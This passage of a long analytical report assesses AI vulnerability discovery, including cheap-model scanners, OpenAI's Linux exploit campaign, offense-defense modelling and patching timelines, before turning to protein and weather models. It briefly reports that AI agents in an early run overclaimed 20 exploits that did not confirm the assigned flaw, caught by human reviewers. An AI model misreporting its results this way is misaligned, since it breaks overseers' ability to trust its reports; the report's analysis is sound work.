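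Fort disputed this within two days. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which uses models from several suppliers in its own system for finding and patching flaws. AISLE benefits if customers accept Fort's claim that "the moat is the system, not the model". It has also found more than 180 externally validated flaws across more than 30 projects.

In his main test, Fort gave the faulty FreeBSD function on its own to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. He told them what the function was for and which of its inputs came from the network. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

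This test leaves out most of the search. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code, and Fort gave the models only the relevant function. He acknowledged this, calling his tests narrow probes of what a model can do once a good harness has isolated the right code. His defence is partly right, because a harness can pass every function in a kernel to a cheap model. But nearly all of those functions are sound, so the usefulness of this approach depends on how often the model flags sound code by mistake.

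Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. Three of the six reported one every time on both versions, so their perfect detection scores did not show that they could tell faulty code from repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right in all six of its runs.

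Across a whole codebase, such an error rate would produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a model flags all 10 along with two-thirds of the sound ones, it raises 6,670 alarms, of which 1 in 667 is real. If it flagged only 1% of the sound functions, it would raise about 110 alarms, and 1 in 11 would be real. Two-thirds is probably too pessimistic for ordinary functions, because they look less like faulty code than repaired functions do. Even so, the false-alarm rate matters more here than whether a model finds the last few flaws.

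The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on a subtle point about how computers compare very large numbers. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, explained most of it. By Fort's own grading, the other six did neither, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, called the code robust. On a third test, a short textbook exercise with code that looks unsafe but isn't, some small open-weight models beat most of the leading commercial ones. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work. That seems right, though one exercise is weak evidence that small models are better at recognising safe code, especially given their results on the repaired FreeBSD function.

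In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested cheap models without picking out the relevant code for them. AISLE built a deliberately simple scanner, nano-analyzer, and released it as open source. For every file in a codebase, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times, with the ability to search the rest of the code. The scanner doesn't run any code or prioritise files. Anthropic's harness instead had Claude rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and began with the most promising.

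AISLE first checked whether the scanner would have caught the FreeBSD flaw given the complete file of 1,653 lines. Three open-weight models took part both in this check and in the earlier comparison of faulty and repaired code, with three runs on each version:

| | Isolated function | Whole file, with nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw in faulty code | 9 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
| Raised a false alarm on repaired code | 4 of 9 runs | 1 of 9 runs |

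The extra review removed most of the false alarms, but the models also missed the flaw a third of the time. Scanning more than once can recover some of those misses. The sample was tiny, and AISLE counted only false alarms about this particular flaw, so the models may have raised others in the same file.

AISLE then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model OpenAI offered in that line. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores more closely, with help from coding assistants, and several were real. Rick Macklem, who maintains FreeBSD's network file system, confirmed one bug and began committing the fix. AISLE also found a memory error that was about 26 years old and wrote a program that triggered it, though FreeBSD's security team had not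 yet decided how serious it was. This scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the experiments cost under $100 in total, not counting staff time.

This is good evidence that a small team can find real, unreported flaws in a large, well-maintained kernel for very little money, but weaker evidence that the strongest models are unnecessary. AISLE's full system had earlier found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, and the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of them. People or stronger models also had to sort the final list. A direct test would be to give Mythos and a cheap model equal budgets on the same code and count the flaws that maintainers accept.

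### Results on real software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws with no human help, and most combined commercial language models with older automated testing tools. DARPA had planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. It announced that the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Four teams released their systems as open source when DARPA announced the results, and the other three were due to follow.

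The $152 figure is the cost per task in that contest, not per flaw found. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. But the systems both found and patched flaws, using models that are now more than a year old, and any team can build on the released code.

Firefox was a harder target because Mozilla had already searched it with several generations of leading models. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, described the browser at the start of 2026 as "one of the world’s most hardened and scrutinized codebases". OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber still found another 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. It also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than people had thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mozilla has since fixed more than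 60 of the findings, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026).

Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the severity of flaws in its own browser, so this is some of the best evidence that a stronger model finds flaws that weaker ones miss. It isn't conclusive, because searching for longer usually turns up more flaws with any model. An older model with a larger budget might have found some of the 81.

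In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran its pipeline on the latest version of the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how a first group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user's programs can reach, which was about 7% of the total, or roughly 2.8 million lines. A second group searched that code for 12 hours and identified 2,308 possible flaws. Over the next 30 hours, other agents tried to trigger each flaw in isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724.

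Reproducing a flaw shows that it exists, but not that it is dangerous. The next agents therefore tried to turn the most promising flaws into exploits, on machines with the normal protections of a Linux distribution switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Many of these shared an underlying flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct flaws. The agents also wrote 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information. An attacker can use the 948 flaws to extend a break-in, but only once they can already run code on the machine.

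The published figures mostly agree. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* gives 948 flaws and an API cost of $1.2 million for the run, and more detailed reports put the cost at $1,213,430. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* puts the number of reproduced flaws at 1,726, but other reports give 1,724, which also matches the success rate of 74.7% that OpenAI quoted. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. Dividing the whole bill by the number of results at each stage gives:

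| Result | Number | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with a working exploit | 948 | $1,280 |
| Previously unknown flaws among these | 588 | $2,064 |

These costs cover only API credits, not the work of building the pipeline or checking its results. OpenAI's researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days. A company without OpenAI's staff would probably spend much more than $1,280 per flaw.

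By the end of the ten days, maintainers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the kernel, and people were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. These add up to 360, the number of flaws that were not new, so OpenAI probably counted a flaw as previously unknown only if it was in neither group. If so, other people were finding more than a third of the same flaws at about the same time, most likely with their own AI tools. They may not have written exploits for them, though, and it is unclear from OpenAI's run which models they used.

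The agents' own claims needed checking. In an early run they reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had taken control of the machine through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned, so they did not confirm the assigned flaw. OpenAI then added an independent check for this. Microsoft's CyberGym score had a similar problem, because any crash at first counted as a success.

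Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI also compared its costs with the prizes hacking contests pay for Linux exploits, and valued the 948 at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. This comparison is weak. Contests pay those prices because such exploits are rare, and no organiser would pay them for a thousand at once. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says that the whole account reads like marketing for the model OpenAI launched a day later, but that the results can't be ignored.

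### How much the stronger model added

Three OpenAI models have developed exploits for the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5-Cyber developed 24, GPT-5.6 Sol 166, and GPT-6 Cyber 948. Sol and GPT-6 Cyber used the same harness, so the whole increase between them might be due to the model.

But OpenAI also spent more. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* puts the cost of the July run with Sol at $513,690, or about $3,095 per exploit. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and produced 5.7 times as many exploits, or about 2.4 times as many per dollar. At its July rate, Sol would have produced about 392 exploits on the October budget, but the actual number would probably have been lower because the easiest flaws are found first. A little under half of the increase (on a multiplicative scale) could therefore have come from spending more, and the rest from a better model. The kernel also changed between July and October, so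 this split is approximate.

A factor of 2.4 in about three months is a large improvement, but a follower with an older model and a bigger budget would still find hundreds of serious flaws. Extra money would not so easily give it the abilities that only the newer model has. In a sample of the October exploits, OpenAI found at least ten methods it had not seen before, and outside Linux kernel specialists told it the methods were new to them too.

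OpenAI spent about $433 for every thousand lines of code it audited, while AISLE spent less than 1.4 cents, over 30,000 times less. OpenAI got 948 flaws with working exploits and patches, while AISLE got a short list of possible flaws to check by hand and a few confirmed bugs. A cheap first pass is still worth doing for a team with little money.

### What a modest team can do in late 2026

A team with a few security engineers and a budget of thousands of dollars can now do much of the early work of finding software flaws. Small models can describe a codebase, search each part for common types of flaw, and discard many of their own false alarms. They are most useful for finding memory errors in C and C++, where a crash confirms the finding. The team can run open-weight models on its own machines, so no supplier can stop the search and sensitive code can stay on site. Merging duplicate findings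 and writing reports don't need a leading model either.

Reproducing a software flaw used to take a lot of preparation, because somebody had to build an environment for running the software, making it fail and recording what happened. A strong model can now help with that. According to OpenAI's *patch the planet*, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a testing lab in less than a day, and estimated that the work would have taken at least several weeks by hand. Cloudflare also used Mythos Preview to improve its harness.

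This somewhat weakens Fort's argument. If the advantage lies in the system around the model, and a strong model can build much of that system, then whoever has the strong model can easily get the system too. But a team may need the strong model only briefly. Once the system works, the team can keep running it with cheaper models, even if it later loses access to the strong one.

The strongest models are still worth their cost for searching code that many people have already searched, as the Firefox results suggest, and for judging how dangerous a flaw is. When OpenAI's team searched Linux, the agents proposed thousands of possible flaws, and the hard part was working out which ones were real and which the maintainers should fix first. AISLE and OpenAI both place the bottleneck after discovery, and their agreement is more convincing because they have opposite commercial interests in this dispute.

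Fort and OpenAI differ on how well weaker models can write exploits. Fort found that small models could discuss how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none found Mythos's solution to the main practical obstacle, and he did not run their alternatives. He argues that defenders can often manage without a full exploit. OpenAI expects that within a few years frontier models will be able to find any flaw in a project, and that less capable models may be able to write exploits once the flaws are disclosed. These views are compatible because writing an exploit for a secret flaw in a well-protected system is hard, but a public report and a patch show where the flaw is and often how to trigger it.

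Strong models may also partly replace expert guidance. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested one of OpenAI's less restricted models in a mock power plant and gave it almost no information about the site. The model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers, then found two zero-days in the software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut off power when something goes wrong. Very few people have spent years searching this kind of software for flaws, so a national grid operator with no specialists might gain more from a strong model than Mozilla does.

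Patching still needs people, whatever the budget. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, some fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. OpenAI has researchers review each of its patches. A team that spends all of a modest budget on finding flaws may end up with many accurate reports and nobody free to act on them.

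## Whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same tools

Attackers can use the same flaw-finding systems as defenders, and they have less to do once they find a flaw, because they need only one working exploit. Defenders have to write a patch that breaks nothing else, persuade maintainers to accept it and get users to install it. But one patch to a popular program can protect millions of machines.

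Scholars have disputed for decades whether cyberspace favours attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side, asked how AI would change them, and found no single answer. His list includes the arguments that attackers need to succeed only once and that they must get through every defence, either of which can be right depending on the target. The outcome in a particular case depends on how many usable flaws remain, how often attackers and defenders find the same ones, how long fixes take to write and install, and how many flaws an attack needs.

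### A pool of 1,000 flaws

Suppose that the software a country depends on contains 1,000 usable flaws. Defenders find and fix 900 of them, and attackers independently find 300. Defenders missed a tenth of the pool, so they probably also missed about a tenth of what the attackers found, which leaves 30 flaws open to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the general formula. If there are N flaws, defenders find D and attackers find A, then

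open flaws = A × (N − D) / N

which in this case is 300 × 100 / 1,000 = 30.

The number of flaws left for attackers falls if both sides tend to find the same ones. Suppose that 500 of the flaws are easy to find and 500 are hard. Defenders find 490 easy ones and 410 hard ones, while attackers find 250 and 50, so the totals are still 900 and 300. Attackers are now left with about 14 flaws instead of 30: 5 easy ones (half of the 10 that defenders missed) and 9 hard ones (a tenth of the 90 that defenders missed). If attackers found only flaws that defenders also found, they would have none left. But attackers who targeted the code that defenders neglect could find all 100 missed flaws.

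Older research suggested that attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to have found any given flaw that a defender found, so defenders' searches did little to reduce the number of flaws attackers could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that a 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, supported this claim but did not settle it. The study estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year.

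Both studies predate language models that can find flaws, and the overlap may be much larger now. By the end of OpenAI's Linux search, other people had fixed or reported 38% of the exploitable flaws. This isn't strictly comparable with RAND's figure, which measures a year of discoveries against a secret stockpile. But it fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that separate searches might find the same flaws more often when they are automated than when people do them, which would favour defenders. An attacker with GPT-6 Cyber would still have had the other 62%, so a follower that relies on everyone else's searches is quite exposed to a leader with a better model.

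Even 30 open flaws may be enough for an attacker to get in. If each has an independent 5% chance of giving a way into a particular target, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. With 14 flaws it is 51%. But a well-designed system makes attackers break through several layers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser exploit that required Anthropic's model to chain four flaws together. If an attacker needs an opening in each of three layers, and has 30 flaws to try against each, the chance of success falls from 79% to 48%. With 14 flaws per layer it is 13%. Fixing more flaws therefore helps most where a target already has several layers of defence.

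An attacker's chance of success also depends on its aim. A criminal gang that fails against one company can try another. A state that wants to disable ten separate targets in the same hour needs all ten attacks to work, and if each has an independent 79% chance, the chance that all succeed is about 9%. That chance could be much higher if the targets run the same software, because one flaw might then open all of them.

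### More searching on both sides

Better tools help both attackers and defenders find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that this helps attackers at first and defenders later. The table applies their formula to the pool of 1,000 flaws, assuming that both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
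| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | 10 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so nearly all the flaws attackers find stay open to attack. As defenders approach full coverage, few flaws remain for attackers to exploit. If both sides search equally hard, the number of open flaws peaks when defenders have found half of all flaws. If attackers find flaws four times as fast, the peak comes earlier but is much higher. By the time attackers have found all 1,000 flaws, defenders have found only 250, so 750 are open to attack.

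The model assumes that the searches are independent, that developers add no new flaws, and that extra effort keeps finding flaws at the same rate until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes, such as allowing some overlap or diminishing returns. New flaws are a more serious complication. They think defence would clearly win in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than developers add new ones.

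A simple example shows how the transition might go. Suppose developers add 500 flaws to a program each year, and defenders then find and fix a tenth of all the flaws in it. The number left at the end of each year settles at 4,500, because developers raise it to 5,000 and defenders remove 500. If a new tool lets defenders find half of the flaws each year instead, they find 2,500 in the first year, 1,500 in the second and 1,000 in the third. The number found each year and the number left both gradually fall towards 500. The software ends up much safer, but for several years users have far more patches to install than before. A better model could then start another surge by finding flaws that the previous one missed.

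Two of the companies that build these models expect a similar course. Writing for Google, deSouza (2026) predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that, after a period of serious risk, code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of defence. This precedent is encouraging, but fuzzers only find crashes, while these models can also write exploits.

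Defenders get the later advantage only if they do the searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the best models may become too expensive to run across everything a defender owns, while an attacker can still afford to run them on one part.

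The cost problem seems manageable for widely shared software, since everyone who runs Linux can benefit from the fixes that follow OpenAI's $1.2 million search. But a water company with its own control software would have to pay for the whole search itself. CNAS also argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more, because an attacker may not care about collateral damage. A hospital, for example, can't let an agent repair its network if the agent sometimes shuts down the wrong machine.

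### What the 2026 figures show

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, allows a rough test of the idea that attackers gain first. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly averages are:

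| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Already public (all minus zero-days) | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model covers only zero-days. Attackers exploited about 11 of these a month in the first eight months of 2026, a rise of about three a month. Much of the increase came in August, when they exploited 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The other seven months averaged about 9.4, not far above the 2025 level. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Google count, gives 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The total of about 88 for the first eight months of 2026 is nearly a normal year's total, but not a dramatic increase.

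Google can count only the attacks that somebody notices. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gives two possible explanations for the small rise. AI may not yet be good enough to find important zero-days in large numbers, or attackers may be finding them and using them unnoticed. He thinks the second is less likely. The first explanation is hard to accept for the best models, given OpenAI's Linux results, but most attackers probably had weaker ones. In a separate report, Google describes the first time it caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had produced. Google may have stopped that attack before it began.

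The increase in attacks on high-risk flaws is more worrying than the number of disclosures. Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but they exploited high-risk flaws about four times as often as in 2025. Google gives this rating to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, with serious effects and no major obstacle. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and public reports, but its figures can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

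There is less evidence about repair. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November 2026 that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", as ITPro quotes him. If this continues, the Linux kernel may be past the peak of a surge like the one in the example above. But this is a single remark, made three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, and it concerns the kernel's source code, while many phones, routers and servers run older versions.

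### Between discovery and installation

Most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves these out because it treats a flaw as closed once defenders find it. In practice, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it until somebody patches it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, according to Carlini and colleagues. Anthropic had people check the most severe reports before sending them on, partly to avoid overwhelming the maintainers.

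Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn about two-fifths of the Firefox and Windows patches it worked on into functioning exploits, according to Digital Trends. Attackers are trying this too. According to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026), Google reported in November 2026 that it had found a server with a system of AI agents that compares software before and after security updates and develops exploits for the flaws it identifies. The system used locally hosted models, so an AI company could not simply have cut off its access.

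Attackers now often exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. An AI agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which lets staff control computers from elsewhere. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. *Google's Cloud Threat Horizons Report* puts the time from disclosure to breach at under 72 hours.

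Installing fixes has been much slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* put the median time to fix exploited flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and the gateways that staff use to connect from home, at 32 days. Owners had fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws. Edge devices are attractive targets because they can be reached from the internet, and their flaws made up 14% of those that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026.

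Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 flaws, defenders release their 900 patches evenly over a year, users take 30 days to install each one, and attackers take 4 days to develop an exploit. Each patch then leaves an opening of 26 days, so about 900 × 26 / 365 = 64 flaws are open at any moment. If attackers can exploit two-fifths of them, they have about 26 usable flaws, nearly as many as the 30 that only they know about. If users installed patches within 7 days, the 26 would fall to about 3. If defenders released twice as many patches and users still took 30 days to install them, the 26 would rise to about 51.

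For a country that already finds most of its software flaws, faster patching may therefore help more than a better model. Early access to powerful models also helps defenders much less if they spend the whole head start finding flaws and have no time left to install the patches.

Defenders can also plan for attackers getting in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who first chooses how much to spend on prevention and on response, and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. Prevention makes a break-in less likely, and a faster response shortens it. In one set of calculations, the defender did best by putting all its extra spending into response when attacks were cheapest. The best combination of prevention and response that was just enough to deter the attacker cost 24% less than prevention alone. The exact numbers depend on the values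 chosen for the model, but the result suggests that a state needs more than the ability to find flaws if AI makes attacks very cheap.

Defenders may still need to find and remove intruders after they patch a flaw. In September 2026 attackers were exploiting flaws in NetScaler, a network product made by Citrix. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the patch. He warned that patching alone might not remove an intruder, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

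### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can remove some flaws without finding each one. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. C and C++ allow these errors, but memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them through automatic checks. Rewriting a program in Rust therefore removes most of its memory errors, including ones that only an attacker knew about.

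Developers can get much of this benefit by using a safer language for new code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers moved new work to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. This works partly because new code tends to contain more flaws than old code, which has usually had years of testing and repair.

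AI could make full rewrites cheaper. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, going by OpenAI's figures. At 10 tokens per line, writing it out once would take 400 million tokens, or $20,000 at Astra's prices. Even if planning, testing and corrections took a hundred times as many tokens, the rewrite would cost $2 million, less than twice as much as OpenAI's search for flaws. Checking that the new kernel behaves like the old one would be harder, because other programs may depend on the old kernel's quirks and developers can't easily test code for hardware they don't have. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes.

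Memory-safe languages don't prevent every memory error. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found one in a program that runs virtual machines, written in such a language, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Such programs must work directly with memory to communicate with hardware, so the language lets programmers bypass its checks in certain places. The BeyondTrust flaw, which let outsiders run their own text as a command, had nothing to do with memory and could have occurred in any language.

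Machine-checked proof, also called formal verification, can rule out many more kinds of mistake. Developers write a specification, a precise description of what the program must and must not do. They then build a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a small, trusted program checks each step. Testing can only show that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried.

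Proving that software meets its specification has taken too much work for most projects. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof itself took about 11 person-years. At the same rate, a proof for Linux would take around 50,000 person-years, and probably more, because Linux's developers did not design it with proof in mind. AI may greatly reduce this work, because a proof checker is an excellent verifier for reinforcement learning. People still have to decide what the specification should require.

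A program can meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification leaves something out. In 2017 the researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, although others had proved the security of the exchange that sets up each connection. The proofs were correct but did not cover an attacker tricking a device into installing the same encryption key twice, which was enough to expose some of its traffic.

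Neither remedy stops an attacker who has a stolen password, because even a flawless login program lets in anyone who enters the right password. *Google's Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of incidents at least partly to compromised identities, such as stolen passwords or access tokens. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 exploiting software flaws overtook tricking people as attackers' most common way in. Both findings can be true, because the companies study different incidents and an attacker who gets in through a flaw often steals passwords next. If software becomes harder to exploit, attackers will probably rely more on stolen identities.

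Old devices are harder to protect. A factory controller or home router may never get another update once its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business. AI might help the owner write replacement software, but the device may accept only software signed by its maker, or have too little memory to run the replacement. The owner can disconnect the device, put a protective layer in front of it or buy a new one. If two countries have equally good systems for finding flaws, the one that can afford to replace its old equipment could remain safer for years.

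## Narrow systems in scientific discovery

Protein prediction and weather forecasting are two of the scientific fields where specialized models have done best. In both, much smaller teams nearly caught up with the leading developers within a couple of years. But these models could train on decades of public measurements, which most sciences lack.

### How a protein model works

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts it in minutes. The user enters the sequence of each protein, the letters of any DNA or RNA, and the chemical structure of any small molecule, such as a drug, and the model predicts how they fit together. According to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, the model was far more accurate than the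 best existing tools for fitting drugs to proteins, even though those tools were specialized for that task.

The software first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain of amino acids tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one spoils the fit unless the other changes too. The network uses these clues to estimate how every pair of positions relates. *A brief guideline for the studies of structure-function relationship of ion channels* describes how the network then places the atoms by a process called diffusion. During training, the developer adds random noise to the known positions of atoms, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes noise in many small steps, settling the overall arrangement first and the fine details last.

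The prediction comes with confidence scores. One, pLDDT, rates the structure around each atom from 0 to 100. Another, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far out of place one part would be if another part were correct. Users need both because the model may predict the shapes of two parts correctly but misplace them relative to each other. The model also learned to predict these scores from the same data, so they are least reliable for molecules unlike any it trained on.

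The training data come mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists have deposited measured structures since 1971. These are static snapshots of moving molecules. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains that the predictions also leave out the water and ions that surround proteins in cells. *Structural bioinformatic studies of eight integral transmembrane NADPH oxidases* reports that AlphaFold 3 has trouble with proteins that switch between several shapes or have regions with no fixed shape, and that it sometimes predicts plausible structures that don't exist.

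It also seems to rely partly on memory. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes an experiment in which Masters and colleagues altered a drug's binding pocket so that the drug should no longer have fitted, but the model still tended to put it there. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* found that AlphaFold 3 and a rival, Boltz-2, were also less accurate at placing drugs that bind away from a protein's main pocket, even when they predicted the protein itself well. This is a serious weakness because chemists particularly want help with unfamiliar binding sites.

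### How long AlphaFold's lead lasted

DeepMind released the code and parameters of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, in July 2021, but not the software for training it. OpenFold, a project led from Columbia University, rebuilt that software and released its own trained version about a year later. AlphaFold 3 is a better test of how fast others can reproduce DeepMind's work, because at first DeepMind offered it only through a website that limited daily use.

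| Release | Date | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Who may use the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | 4 | Anyone, after an initial ban on commercial use |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | Anyone, under the MIT licence |
| AlphaFold 3's code and parameters | November 2024 | 6 | Academics and nonprofits, on request |
| Boltz-2 | June 2025 | 13 | Anyone, under the MIT licence |
| OpenFold3-preview | October 2025 | 17 | Anyone, under the Apache 2.0 licence |

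A start-up built Chai-1, and a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-1. They could move quickly because DeepMind had published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3's design, which Chai-1 follows closely, according to *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*. SynBioBeta's *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3* reports that OpenFold3 came from Columbia, Seoul National University and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. DeepMind has not loosened AlphaFold 3's terms in response. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of the model on different processors, reports that the terms, when checked in November 2026, dated from November 2024.

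DeepMind's lead in accuracy has outlasted its lead in availability. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and T-cell receptors, the molecules the immune system uses to recognise intruders. Reviewers disagree about whether Boltz-2 is better than AlphaFold 3. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says it is clearly better, especially for antibodies, while *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts it slightly behind. At launch, OpenFold3's developers claimed to match AlphaFold 3 only on single RNA molecules, and the OpenFold Consortium still listed better antibody predictions as a major priority for 2026.

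An open model good enough for much ordinary work arrived in about six months. On the hardest tasks, open models took more than a year to catch up or still fall slightly short. The remaining gap may matter less than the failures that all these models share. On FoldBench, an independent test, AlphaFold 3 was better than the other models at fitting antibodies to their targets, but it succeeded in only 47.9% of cases and produced a high-quality result in 13.4%.

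Training was inexpensive. DeepMind used 256 Nvidia A100 processors for about 20 days, which would cost roughly $250,000 at $2 an hour per processor. Running the finished models costs even less. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026), a study of how protein models work internally, ran OpenFold and Boltz-1 on a workstation, and each model fitted on a single graphics processor.

Followers caught up with AlphaFold 3 because governments had already paid for the expensive part, the data, and given it away. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reports that the OpenFold team trained OpenFold3 on more than 300,000 measured structures, all of them public. The American branch of the Protein Data Bank assumes that measuring a typical structure again would cost about $100,000. At that price, replacing 300,000 would cost $30 billion, or more than 100,000 times the cost of training AlphaFold 3.

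The leader may also be further ahead than comparisons between public models suggest. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, announced a drug-design system that it said more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on difficult combinations of proteins and drugs. It did not release the model, so outsiders can't test this. If the claim is right, the open teams have been catching up with AlphaFold 3 after its maker had already replaced it.

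### Weather forecasting

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere. An AI model instead learns from past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast.

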